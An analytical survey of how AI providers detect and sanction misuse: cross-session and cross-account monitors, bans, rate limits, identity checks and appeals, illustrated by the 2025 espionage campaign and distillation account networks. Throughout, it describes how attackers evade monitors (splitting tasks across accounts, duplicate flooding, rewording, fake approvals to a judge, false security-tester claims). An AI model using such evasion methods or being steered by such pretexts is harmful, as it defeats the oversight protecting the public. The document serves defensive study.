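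A balanced test set also makes every detector look more precise than it would be in use. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, avoid F1 because it changes with the share of harmful cases in the test. Magnet wrongly flagged six of 168 harmless cases, a rate of 3.6%. In the earlier example of a million users, 100 of them attackers, that rate would reduce Magnet's precision to 0.2%. Six errors are too few to estimate the rate accurately, but even a third of that rate would leave precision below 1%.

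Isak and Dressman also tried to hide the attacks. Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the three detectors, although their introduction argues that such noise weakens a compressed history. Recall fell more when they repeated the messages of one session in each of 100 attacks.

| Copies of the session | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed history | 59% | 70% | 64% | 71% | 44% | 43% |
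| Magnet | 73% | 70% | 65% | 62% | 66% | 66% |

The compressed history held up until there were 20 copies, enough for a single message to fill all 20 of its slots. This is a real weakness of Isak and Dressman's version, but removing duplicates would probably fix it. Azarafrooz's buffer merges similar entries when it is full, so the test provides little evidence about that design. An attacker could still try to fill any ranked buffer, including the suspicion buffer, with varied prompts that score high but are innocent.

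Magnet's recall should never have fallen below 73%, because copies cannot remove a mark from the record. It fell to 62%, presumably because the language model didn't mark the same outputs the same way each time. That 11-point drop is several times as large as Magnet's three-point lead in the main comparison.

### Harmless users who gather the same parts

If marks never expire, mistaken ones accumulate. Suppose the language model wrongly marks each of the four parts in 0.5% of harmless sessions, independently, and that three marked parts trigger a flag. The chance that a harmless user has been flagged is 0.3% after 20 sessions, 17% after 100 and 96% after 500. A provider could let old marks expire, but a patient attacker could then wait for their marks to disappear.

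The suspicion buffer has a similar problem, since a longer history gives a harmless user more chances to produce 30 alarming prompts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a later system that compares many accounts, where ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and raised false positives.

Magnet can also flag an innocent user when its marks are correct. A security trainer who prepares a mock phishing campaign for a company's staff needs every part that a criminal needs. Magnet would record those parts accurately and flag the trainer, and a better language model would not prevent this. Isak and Dressman don't test such users separately, and random ChatGPT conversations probably contain few of them. The closest evidence comes from Azarafrooz's harmless cases that resemble attacks, where the best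 setup still raised false alarms in three of 14. The choice of harmless users may also help explain why the suspicion buffer's precision looks so much worse than Magnet's, since Brown and colleagues tested the buffer against people asking about hazardous biology.

A fairer test would include harmless people who want the same things as attackers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, generated 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code that 91 attacks needed. They ran the code to check that each answer supplied the same function. A monitor cannot distinguish these requests from an attacker's by the code they produce, so it has to rely on who is collecting the answers. But no harmless user in this test collects all the parts of an attack, so the test does not cover the security trainer.

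Sun and colleagues also point out that a service may merge the requests of unrelated people. If 50 employees share a company account, one may ask for A, another for B and a third for C. The account's record then contains three of the four parts, although nobody in the company has more than one.

### Lists, late warnings and second accounts

Magnet can only find attacks that an expert has already broken into parts. Isak and Dressman compare it to signature-based security software, which recognizes known threats well and misses new ones. They report results for two projects whose parts they had worked out themselves, which is about the most favorable case for a method that needs a list of parts. The suspicion buffer needs no such list, but it also relies on known attacks, because Brown and colleagues trained its scoring model on examples of the same attack they then used to test it.

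A good list also fails if the attacker gets some of the parts elsewhere. Someone who finds C in a library and gets D from another company's model has only A and B on record. The provider could flag accounts at two parts instead of three, but at the error rate assumed above, that would raise the share of harmless users flagged after 20 sessions from 0.3% to nearly 5%. Isak and Dressman expect that attackers would do even better by sending each part to the model least likely to refuse it.

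A correct flag can also come too late. Pramod and colleagues tested when 17 monitor setups raised the alarm in about 6,200 transcripts of single conversations. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. On split tasks, the monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95, but every monitor was poor at raising the alarm in that interval. The same problem applies to a record kept across sessions, over weeks instead of minutes. Magnet's threshold offers some control over timing, since flagging at three parts of four leaves a chance to withhold the last one before the user has everything.

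Finally, neither record carries over to an attacker's second account. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts has drawbacks for the attacker, because each new account may need another payment method or identity check, and the switching itself may look unusual. But an attacker who gets A and B through one account and C and D through another leaves only two parts in each account's record, below the threshold of three.

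## Bans, rate limits and new accounts at AI companies

Keeping a record for each account is less useful the more easily users can get a second one. After AI companies detect misuse, they warn users, restrict features, suspend or ban accounts, and check identities, and each of these measures makes starting over somewhat harder.

### What companies do after detection

At OpenAI, automated systems flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff then look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. If they find a bannable offense, the company may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

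OpenAI has a zero-tolerance policy on using its tools to assist in violence, but its penalties for some other offenses can escalate. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026), people who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material may get a warning or a temporary suspension, and repeated violations may lead to permanent removal.

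Anthropic bans accounts too, but it also limits what some accounts can do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a verification program that lets defenders keep using Claude for security work that could also help attackers. According to Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), new accounts on its API (the interface through which other software uses Claude) can no longer alter the text that comes before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation. Attackers had used such edits to make Claude reveal that reasoning. Someone who opens a new account after a ban on an old one can therefore do less with it.

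### How many accounts a success costs

Suppose that each try at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p = 1%, and that each failure brings a ban with probability b = 20%. A ban doesn't change the odds of the next try, because the attacker continues on a new account with everything they have learned. The expected number of tries is still 1/p, or 100. On average 99 of those fail, and a fifth of the failures, or 19.8, bring a ban. Counting the account they began with, the attacker needs

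1 + b(1 − p)/p = 1 + 0.2 × 99 = 20.8 accounts.

The bans force the attacker to open about 20 replacement accounts. If each takes two minutes and a new email address, the attacker loses about 40 minutes. If each requires $500 worth of someone else's identity papers, the attacker spends about $10,000. Economists call the first situation "cheap pseudonyms."

| Chance that a try succeeds | Chance that a failure brings a ban | Expected tries | Expected accounts |
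|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 | 2 |
| 1% | 20% | 100 | 21 |
| 1% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 1,000 | 201 |

Making the model ten times harder to break multiplies both the attempts and the accounts an attacker needs by ten. Banning the attacker after every failure, instead of every fifth one, multiplies only the accounts, by five. An attack made of harmless-looking requests will rarely trigger a ban, and the top row shows that bans then achieve little.

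These are averages, and some attackers are lucky. About a fifth would succeed by their fifth account and half by their 14th.

A system of warnings reduces the number of accounts an attacker needs. If the provider warns at the first flag, suspends at the second and bans at the third, the expected number falls from 21 to about seven. The attacker also learns from the warnings which requests to change. But warnings protect innocent people. The harmless user in the earlier example, who had a 39% chance of at least one false flag, has only a 1.4% chance of three. A provider that wants to ban at the first flag needs either a far more accurate monitor or a human reviewer who catches most of the mistakes.

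The calculation also counts every success as new work, although a method that works once often works again. Anthropic's September report describes an AI lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab then ran a much larger campaign with the techniques that had worked. Any accounts it lost during the search were a one-time loss, however much it extracted afterwards.

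### Measuring a ban in hours

A developer can include the price of new accounts in its safety tests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might do so. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In this example, the developer suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, warns them if they continue and then bans them. It reports the most serious cases to the authorities after a human review. It also checks identities to make it harder for banned users to return.

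If the developer kept banning its red-teamers during a test, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be noisier, so Clymer and colleagues split the test in two. In the main evaluation, the developer doesn't ban red-teamers but tells them when it would have, and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. The size of the penalty depends on how long a second red team takes to get past the identity checks. Experts estimate the time for routes that testers can't legally try.

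With the numbers above, 100 tries at six minutes each would take ten hours. If the second team needed five hours to set up a new account, the bans would add 99 hours, bringing the total to nearly three weeks of full-time work. The developer would then compare that total with experts' estimates of how long attackers would keep trying. Nearly all of the deterrent in this example comes from the time needed to set up new accounts, so an error in that estimate matters far more than an error in the time per try.

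Clymer and colleagues apply the method to novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Replacement accounts would have to cost about $1,500 each on average to use up that budget. They suggest that a developer needs to run the ban evaluation only once for each set of identity checks. That seems optimistic, because the price of an account can fall while the checks stay the same, for example when someone starts selling verified accounts in bulk.

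### What rate limits add

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given period. Providers set such limits largely to share out computing capacity, but they also delay attackers. If an attacker needs N tries, each account allows L tries a day, and the attacker runs m accounts in parallel, the tries take

N / (L × m) days.

At ten tries a day, 100 tries take ten days on one account and half a day on 20 accounts.

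Delaying an attacker helps most if the provider uses the time to improve its defenses. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. An attacker with 20 accounts could finish before the next update, but an attacker with one account would face about ten updates, and what they learned on the first day might no longer apply on the last.

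Rate limits and bans also stop some of the same attempts. If a fifth of failed attempts lead to a ban, an account lasts about five attempts on average, so most accounts would be banned before they reached a limit of ten. A rate limit does more against people who rarely trigger an alarm, although they can respond by spreading their attempts over more accounts.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organizations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organizations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

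The attackers' software split each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and assigned them to instances of Claude. Because separate sessions don't share memory, the software also tracked the state of the attack across them. Claude wrote files listing what it had found, so that the attackers could resume after an interruption or hand the work to another team. To get past Claude's refusals, the attackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing defenses.

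Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, said in sworn testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025 that the group had built a network of accounts and hidden where its traffic came from. He said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, when one of its monitoring systems triggered a human investigation. Those systems include classifiers for cyberattacks and rules that match known malicious patterns. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organizations.

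There is little evidence that automatic cross-session monitoring caught this attack. Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature" of the attack triggered detection, which suggests that activity over time mattered, but it doesn't say whether the system that detected the attack had combined several sessions or accounts. Investigators clearly did combine them afterwards to decide whom to ban, since they had to find the rest of the network first.

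The bans were also slow compared with the attack. At the attack's peak, the group's software made thousands of requests, often several per second. If detection took the full two weeks, some accounts could have stayed open for more than three weeks after the first confirmed attack. Anthropic doesn't give the number of accounts or say whether the group returned with new ones, so the case doesn't show how much the bans hindered the attackers.

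### The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They found no credible and imminent planning, so OpenAI closed the account without telling the police.

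She evaded the ban with a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI already had a system for finding banned people who open new accounts, but it missed hers. According to WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), the company discovered the account only after the police had announced her name, and then gave it to them.

OpenAI could evidently connect the second account to her once it had a name to look for. Perhaps its automatic system didn't use her name, or didn't count it as strong enough evidence. Names are poor evidence on a service with hundreds of millions of users, because many users have the same name.

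O'Leary's letter doesn't describe what the shooter did with the second account, and nothing in it shows that a more effective ban would have prevented the killings. A ban matters a great deal when the danger is what the model might supply, but less when the conversations are mainly a sign of what someone may do elsewhere. In the second case, closing the account can even stop the provider from seeing what the person is saying, and the decision about contacting the police may matter more than the ban.

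OpenAI has since changed how it decides whether to refer an account. O'Leary wrote that the new criteria recognize that some users never mention the target, means and timing of planned violence, and that OpenAI would refer the account from June 2025 if the company discovered it today. She also promised better detection of repeat violators, with priority for the most dangerous.

### Account networks built to survive bans

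The clearest evidence about replacement accounts comes from distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and made the attributions itself, though it says industry partners corroborated some of them.

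Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Anthropic connected the accounts by comparing internet addresses, payment methods, request timing and other technical data. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. A typical request asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and its text alone would have revealed little. The pattern was much easier to recognize when tens of thousands of variations arrived through hundreds of accounts.

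Anthropic's September report describes a larger case, in which operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. They had two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. By the earlier formula, someone with a 1% success rate and a 20% ban rate could expect about 240 successes from 5,000 accounts. The operators' requests must have succeeded far more often than that, because most looked like ordinary work.

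The second pool also shows a weakness in measuring bans by how long they delay an attacker. Preparing thousands of accounts takes effort, but an attacker can do it in advance and switch to them almost immediately after a ban. The attacker loses what they spent on the banned accounts but is barely delayed. Proxy services lower this cost by spreading it over many customers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another Chinese company.

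Rate limits would have had to be severe to stop any of this. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, one roughly every 100 seconds. A limit could have reduced that, but it would also have interrupted programmers whose agents work all day. Moonshot's traffic was spread more thinly. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it divided them evenly, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, which is less than many casual users send.

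Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind a group of accounts and act against them together. It also reduces what each account can obtain. For example, Claude summarizes its reasoning before it responds, which makes the text less useful for training another model. Some evidence suggests that making copying harder worked better than closing accounts. Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable after the model's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to copying Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

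### What 832 banned accounts reveal

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) had used Claude to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means working through a network after breaking into one part of it. Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

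The 832 accounts are not a representative sample of bans, because Anthropic chose accounts whose activity it knew in enough detail to classify. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also didn't measure whether the banned people stopped. They use "accounts" and "actors" almost interchangeably, although one attacker may have many accounts. If each person in the sample had used 21 accounts, the 832 would have belonged to about 40 people.

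The most useful finding for deciding on sanctions is that the number of techniques someone uses indicates little about how dangerous they are. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques, but several low-risk actors used more. The group differed in having software that let Claude chain the steps together with little human help. A provider that escalated from warnings to bans by counting kinds of violation would have treated this group much like an ordinary offender.

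### Identity checks

A ban does little if the user can easily open a new account, so companies can strengthen bans by making accounts harder to open. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks some individuals for an original government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organizations also have to give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona, collects and stores the images, which Anthropic can consult when it reviews an appeal. OpenAI also asks some users for identification, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions.

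An ID check limits the number of accounts only if one document can't verify many of them. If a provider only confirmed that each passport was genuine, the attacker in the earlier example could use the same passport 21 times. To prevent this, the provider has to compare documents across accounts and keep a record of those belonging to people it has banned. That would make it much easier to link accounts to the same person, but the record would be far more sensitive than a list of email addresses. Anthropic says it uses the data from ID checks only to confirm who people are and to meet its legal and safety obligations. It is unclear whether that includes matching new users against banned ones.

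Identity checks also have to cover the accounts that attackers use. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic began these checks in April 2026, and that the policy it formalized in July applied to consumer plans but not to Team, Enterprise or API customers. The proxy networks, however, had spread their traffic across the API and third-party cloud platforms. By September, Anthropic could require verification from accounts that showed signs of unauthorized resale or of use in unsupported countries such as China, and it banned accounts that failed.

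A business check can use a registration number to confirm that a company exists without revealing who controls it. Anthropic says that MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

Every measure that makes it harder for an attacker to return also makes it harder for a user banned by mistake. OpenAI may close a user's other accounts and block new ones, so a single error can shut that person out of the service entirely. An honest user might lose years of work, while an attacker with spare accounts loses much less. If the honest user opens another account to recover the work, they look like someone evading a ban.

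OpenAI and Anthropic both allow appeals. OpenAI says it reviews them to confirm the outcome, and Anthropic provides a form that goes to its Safeguards team. Neither company states in these policies how often it bans the wrong person or how many appeals succeed, so readers can't tell from them whether appeals correct most mistakes or only a few.

The number of harmless users who stay banned depends on how many appeal. In the earlier example, roughly 150 harmless users reached three flags. If the provider bans them all and reviewers reverse 90% of the bans that are appealed, 15 users remain banned if everyone appeals, and more than 80 if only half do. Reviewers may also struggle with the same people the monitor misjudged. A toxicologist's history looks alarming to a human too, unless the reviewer can learn what the person does for a living.

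A ban can also punish the owner of a stolen account. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole a company's API key, a password that lets software use Claude, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The provider has to disable a stolen key, but permanently banning the account would shut out the company while the thieves moved on to another stolen key. The same risk arises when a provider acts against a whole organization because of what one employee or intruder did.

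### Ending a conversation

Claude can also end a conversation, a much weaker sanction than a ban. In October 2026, Anthropic added a rule against repeated and needless cruelty toward its models. Sood (2026) reports in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that ending the conversation remains the main way to enforce the rule, and that its wording doesn't explicitly mention bans. The rule targets extreme abuse, so it doesn't cover ordinary frustration, legitimate testing, or manipulation as such.

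When Anthropic first let Claude end conversations, in August 2025, the user could start another immediately. Sood's account of the new rule doesn't mention a waiting period. If Claude ended the conversation after one in five failed jailbreaks, the attacker in the earlier example would need about 21 conversations instead of 21 accounts, and starting a new conversation takes only a click. Someone refining a request would want a new conversation anyway.

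Ending a conversation should do more against gradual escalation, which depends on the earlier turns. But the 2025 version also let users edit an earlier message in the ended conversation and continue from there, which kept the buildup without the message that had gone too far.

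## Monitors that compare many accounts

A banned attacker who opens a new account starts with a clean record but usually keeps the same goal and many of the same prompts. A monitor can compare requests from all accounts and look for related ones. This can be done without identifying the senders, but it requires storing and searching the conversations of a great many harmless people.

### An attack spread over several accounts

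Brown and colleagues, some of whom had built the suspicion buffer, designed such a monitor in May 2026. To test it, they first wrote software that splits work across accounts, much as the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign did. A weak model, gpt-oss-120b, divided a hacking exercise into small jobs that it described as ordinary engineering. Separate copies of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, did the jobs without seeing the whole task.

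The weak model solved none of ten hard exercises alone and 37 to 40% of them with this help. As with the split biology questions, the benefit depended on the attacker having a weak model. The stronger GLM-5 solved 90% both alone and when it handed disguised jobs to GPT-5.2.

A standard monitor that read each session separately caught nearly every attack split within one conversation. At the same setting, it caught only about 20% of those split across accounts.

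### How the monitor gathers evidence

When a request arrives, the standard monitor reads it with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. An embedding model then converts the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor compares the embedding with the center of each cluster, a group of similar requests from any account. It measures similarity by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

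e · c = e₁c₁ + e₂c₂ + …

Here e is the request's embedding and c is a cluster's center. Real embeddings are much longer, but suppose the request's embedding is just (0.8, 0.6) and two clusters have centers at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The similarities are then 0.8 and 0.96. If the threshold for joining is 0.9, the request joins the second cluster and shifts that cluster's center slightly. If neither similarity reached 0.9, the request would start a new cluster.

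Each cluster stores its suspicious requests, without duplicates, ranked by score. A language model judges the stored evidence together only if the new request looks suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster holds several entries above a minimum score and their total passes a threshold. For example, if the monitor required three entries of at least 0.4 with a total of at least 1.5, requests from three accounts that scored 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 would trigger a review, even though each alone might not have.

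The judge reads the most suspicious entries, each labeled with its session, and allows or refuses the new request. It is instructed to treat similar offensive steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and not to refuse a request just because the text mentions vulnerabilities or security exercises. In the experiments, the judge was the same small model that gave the first scores, GPT-4.1 mini, so its advantage came from reading more evidence.

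Grouping the requests keeps the search fast. If a million earlier requests fell into 5,000 clusters, the monitor would make 5,000 comparisons for each new request instead of a million. Brown and colleagues found that about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor, while the rest had to wait for the judge.

### Tests on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attack tasks in harmless traffic from coding and web-browsing agents and repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless traffic. An attack campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request.

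| Harmless traffic, relative to attacks | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows show the largest benefit, since the stateful monitor caught the same share of campaigns with less than half the false positives. At the stricter setting of 1.47%, it caught about five more of the 50 campaigns. The repeat runs changed the harmless traffic but used the same 50 attack tasks, so they don't show how much the result depends on those tasks.

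Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the gap in recall is 6 to 12 points with the smaller amount of harmless traffic and 11 with the larger, at different false-positive rates. Still, there is good reason to expect it, because more harmless traffic puts more innocent requests into each cluster, which makes the harmful ones harder for the judge to pick out.

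The stateful monitor also stopped attacks earlier. With the larger background, a measure of the slowest detections fell by about 30%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Missed campaigns counted at their full length, so part of this improvement reflects higher recall. Even 25 steps may do serious damage, and an attacker keeps whatever the agents found before the refusal.

The false-positive rates are high for a large service. In a stream of 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a rate of 1.47% means interrupting 400 harmless conversations. If only one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the monitor would interrupt about 147 harmless conversations for every harmful one in the traffic. A provider might accept some of these errors when the penalty is a refusal, which is much milder than a ban. It couldn't safely ban people on this evidence, because a match shows only that two requests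 are similar, and strangers can send similar requests.

The test also used security exercises as a stand-in for crime. Brown and colleagues told the monitor to forbid exercises that many students and professionals do legitimately, and they acknowledge that such a policy can block defensive work. The harmless traffic came mainly from ordinary programming and web tasks, so the test provides little evidence about how the monitor would treat a penetration tester.

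### Why attackers repeat themselves

Over two months, six red-teamers made more than 100,000 attacks on successive versions of the monitor, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see its scores and clusters and clear its memory of their own attempts, which gave them a large advantage over real attackers.

Red-teamers found they could describe related requests differently enough that the monitor put them in separate clusters, none of which contained enough evidence. Brown and colleagues then let the monitor draw on several nearby clusters at once. Some red-teamers wrote text meant to mislead the judge, such as fake approvals. The monitor caught 528 of 644 of these sessions (82%), and all 29 sessions in which someone split a task within one conversation.

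More surprisingly, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which don't depend on splitting a task. Red-teamers who found promising wording tried variants of it in new sessions, even after switching user IDs. The variants had similar embeddings, so the judge received several versions of the same trick. A standard monitor would have received a single request that looked like a code review. As related activity built up across sessions, the monitor flagged more requests. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first, then levelled off after a few thousand tokens.

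A monitor can therefore detect attackers by what they reuse on a new account. To avoid detection, they have to change a working method until it no longer resembles their earlier attempts, which may stop it from working. Retrying and refining, which have almost no downside against a stateless monitor, thus become riskier with each attempt.

This exercise may overstate how much real attackers repeat themselves. Six people working on the same set of tasks probably produced more similar requests than unrelated strangers would. They could also work in separate copies of the monitor's memory, where the monitor didn't have to pick out their attempts from millions of others. Harmless people also repeat each other. If 30 students asked for help with the same security exercise, their sessions would contain similar offensive steps, which the judge is instructed to treat as strong evidence of misuse.

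### TwinGate: matching requests by purpose

The parts of a split task may look unrelated. Someone planning a bomb might ask about wiring in one session and fertilizer in another, and an ordinary embedding model would place the questions far apart. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to place such questions close together. TwinGate uses no account data, so switching accounts gives the attacker no advantage.

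It has two encoders, small models that turn text into embeddings. One keeps its original training and represents the literal meaning of a request. The other learned from thousands of malicious tasks that language models had split into parts. For each part i, training reduced this quantity, averaged over the other parts p of the same task:

−log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) ]

The z's are embeddings, τ is a constant, and the sum covers every other request in the training batch. The fraction is the share of the total similarity that belongs to the matching part. If that share is 10%, the quantity is 2.3. If training moves the two parts closer and raises the share to 90%, the quantity falls to 0.1. Harmless requests appear only in the sum, so training pushes attack parts away from them without pulling harmless requests together. Sun and colleagues also trained on each original malicious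 task, because its parts often resemble the whole task more than they resemble each other.

In use, TwinGate first checks whether a new request has nearly the same literal meaning as an earlier one. If so, it repeats the earlier verdict, so that a popular harmless question isn't mistaken for a coordinated attack. If not, the trained encoder finds the earlier request with the most similar purpose, and TwinGate refuses the new one if the similarity passes a threshold. The first part of an attack always gets through because there is nothing to match it with.

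TwinGate refused at least one part of more than 76% of malicious tasks (its recall) and refused fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On a stricter subset of the test, the first refusal came at part 2.65 on average, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers by then. Requiring two matches before a refusal lowered recall from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

Sun and colleagues also tested TwinGate against an automated attacker that could keep making new attempts. The attacker's success rate was about 99% without a defense and 9% against TwinGate. As in the other red-teaming exercise, repetition hurt the attacker, because TwinGate stored the failed attempts and matched later ones to them. The success rate rose to 16% when the attacker reworded every request, and to 18% when it used a copy of the trained encoder to optimize its requests.

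The false-positive rate isn't comparable with the much higher rate for Brown and colleagues' monitor, because this one is per request, theirs is per conversation, and the harmless traffic was different. At 0.2% per request, a harmless user who sent 500 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, if the errors were independent. The rate could also rise as the database grows, since each new stored request is another that a harmless question might accidentally match.

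### What TwinGate's dataset leaves out

The dataset contains about 3.6 million requests, based on 8,681 malicious tasks, 250,625 harmless tasks and 603,842 unrelated harmless requests. Sun and colleagues kept the parts of each task together when dividing the data, so the test used only tasks that TwinGate had not seen in training. They also used the same three models to split both harmless and malicious tasks into parts, to prevent TwinGate from recognizing attacks by their writing style.

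TwinGate's data excludes any harmless request that an automatic safety filter flagged as unsafe. This probably removed many questions that toxicologists and security researchers ask. The data also excludes repeated requests, which are common in real traffic. TwinGate's literal encoder is meant to handle repetition, so the main test did little to measure how well it works.

The attacks also varied little, because one program produced all the decompositions using three models, two of them from the Qwen3 family. When Sun and colleagues left one Qwen model's decompositions out of the training data, TwinGate did only slightly worse on attacks from that model. But the training data still included the other Qwen model's decompositions, so the result doesn't show that TwinGate can handle a person who splits tasks in an entirely different way. Later work has also proved a limit on what any monitor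 can infer from accounts it can't link.

Memory also limits TwinGate. A graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could hold about 6 million stored requests, or about an hour of traffic at TwinGate's top speed of 1,700 requests per second. A patient attacker could wait for earlier requests to be dropped, just as they could wait for marks to expire in Magnet. Sun and colleagues merged similar entries to reduce this problem, and performance held up when the database was a quarter as large as the total traffic. At that ratio, remembering 30 days of traffic at full speed would still take more than 180 such processors for each encoder's database. A large provider could afford this, but it would also have to justify keeping the data.

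### A detector that retrains every week

A monitor can also store what it learns in the weights of a classifier. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, because attackers had started using new wording.

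Piet and colleagues then had the detector label each week's new prompts and retrained it on those labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, retraining cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. Using the detector's own labels worked about as well as having people label every prompt.

A detector that trains on its own labels could easily compound its errors, because when it mistakes an attack for a harmless prompt, it then trains on that mistake. The method worked here because most new jailbreaks resembled older ones. The detector recognized a slightly changed version and added it to its training data, which helped it recognize the next change. Brown and colleagues' monitor also benefited from people reusing methods, but here the reuse happened over months, among strangers who shared prompts online.

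Some of that reuse came from the way Piet and colleagues built the dataset. They made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by inserting different harmful questions into 76 templates from a public website, choosing popular or rapidly rising templates more often. Each template appeared about 40 times on average. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it. The results apply better to the jailbreaks that people copied from websites in 2023 than to the automated attacks of 2026.

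Piet and colleagues added a slower test to catch novel jailbreaks. When a prompt produced a harmful reply, their system replaced the harmful question with ten others and checked whether the surrounding text got the model to answer those too. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, more than the retrained detector did, but it found some unfamiliar attacks that the detector had missed. A provider could use it to flag new methods for human review before adding them to the weekly training. An attacker might still have several days to use a method before the next update, whereas an online monitor can use an attempt as evidence immediately.

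### What comparing conversations can reveal

All these systems use other people's conversations, but they differ in what the provider has to store. Brown and colleagues' judge reads excerpts, so the provider has to store text. TwinGate decides by comparing embeddings and earlier verdicts, so a provider could delete the text. Deleting it would expose users less, but it would also make appeals harder, because a reviewer couldn't read the earlier request that caused a refusal.

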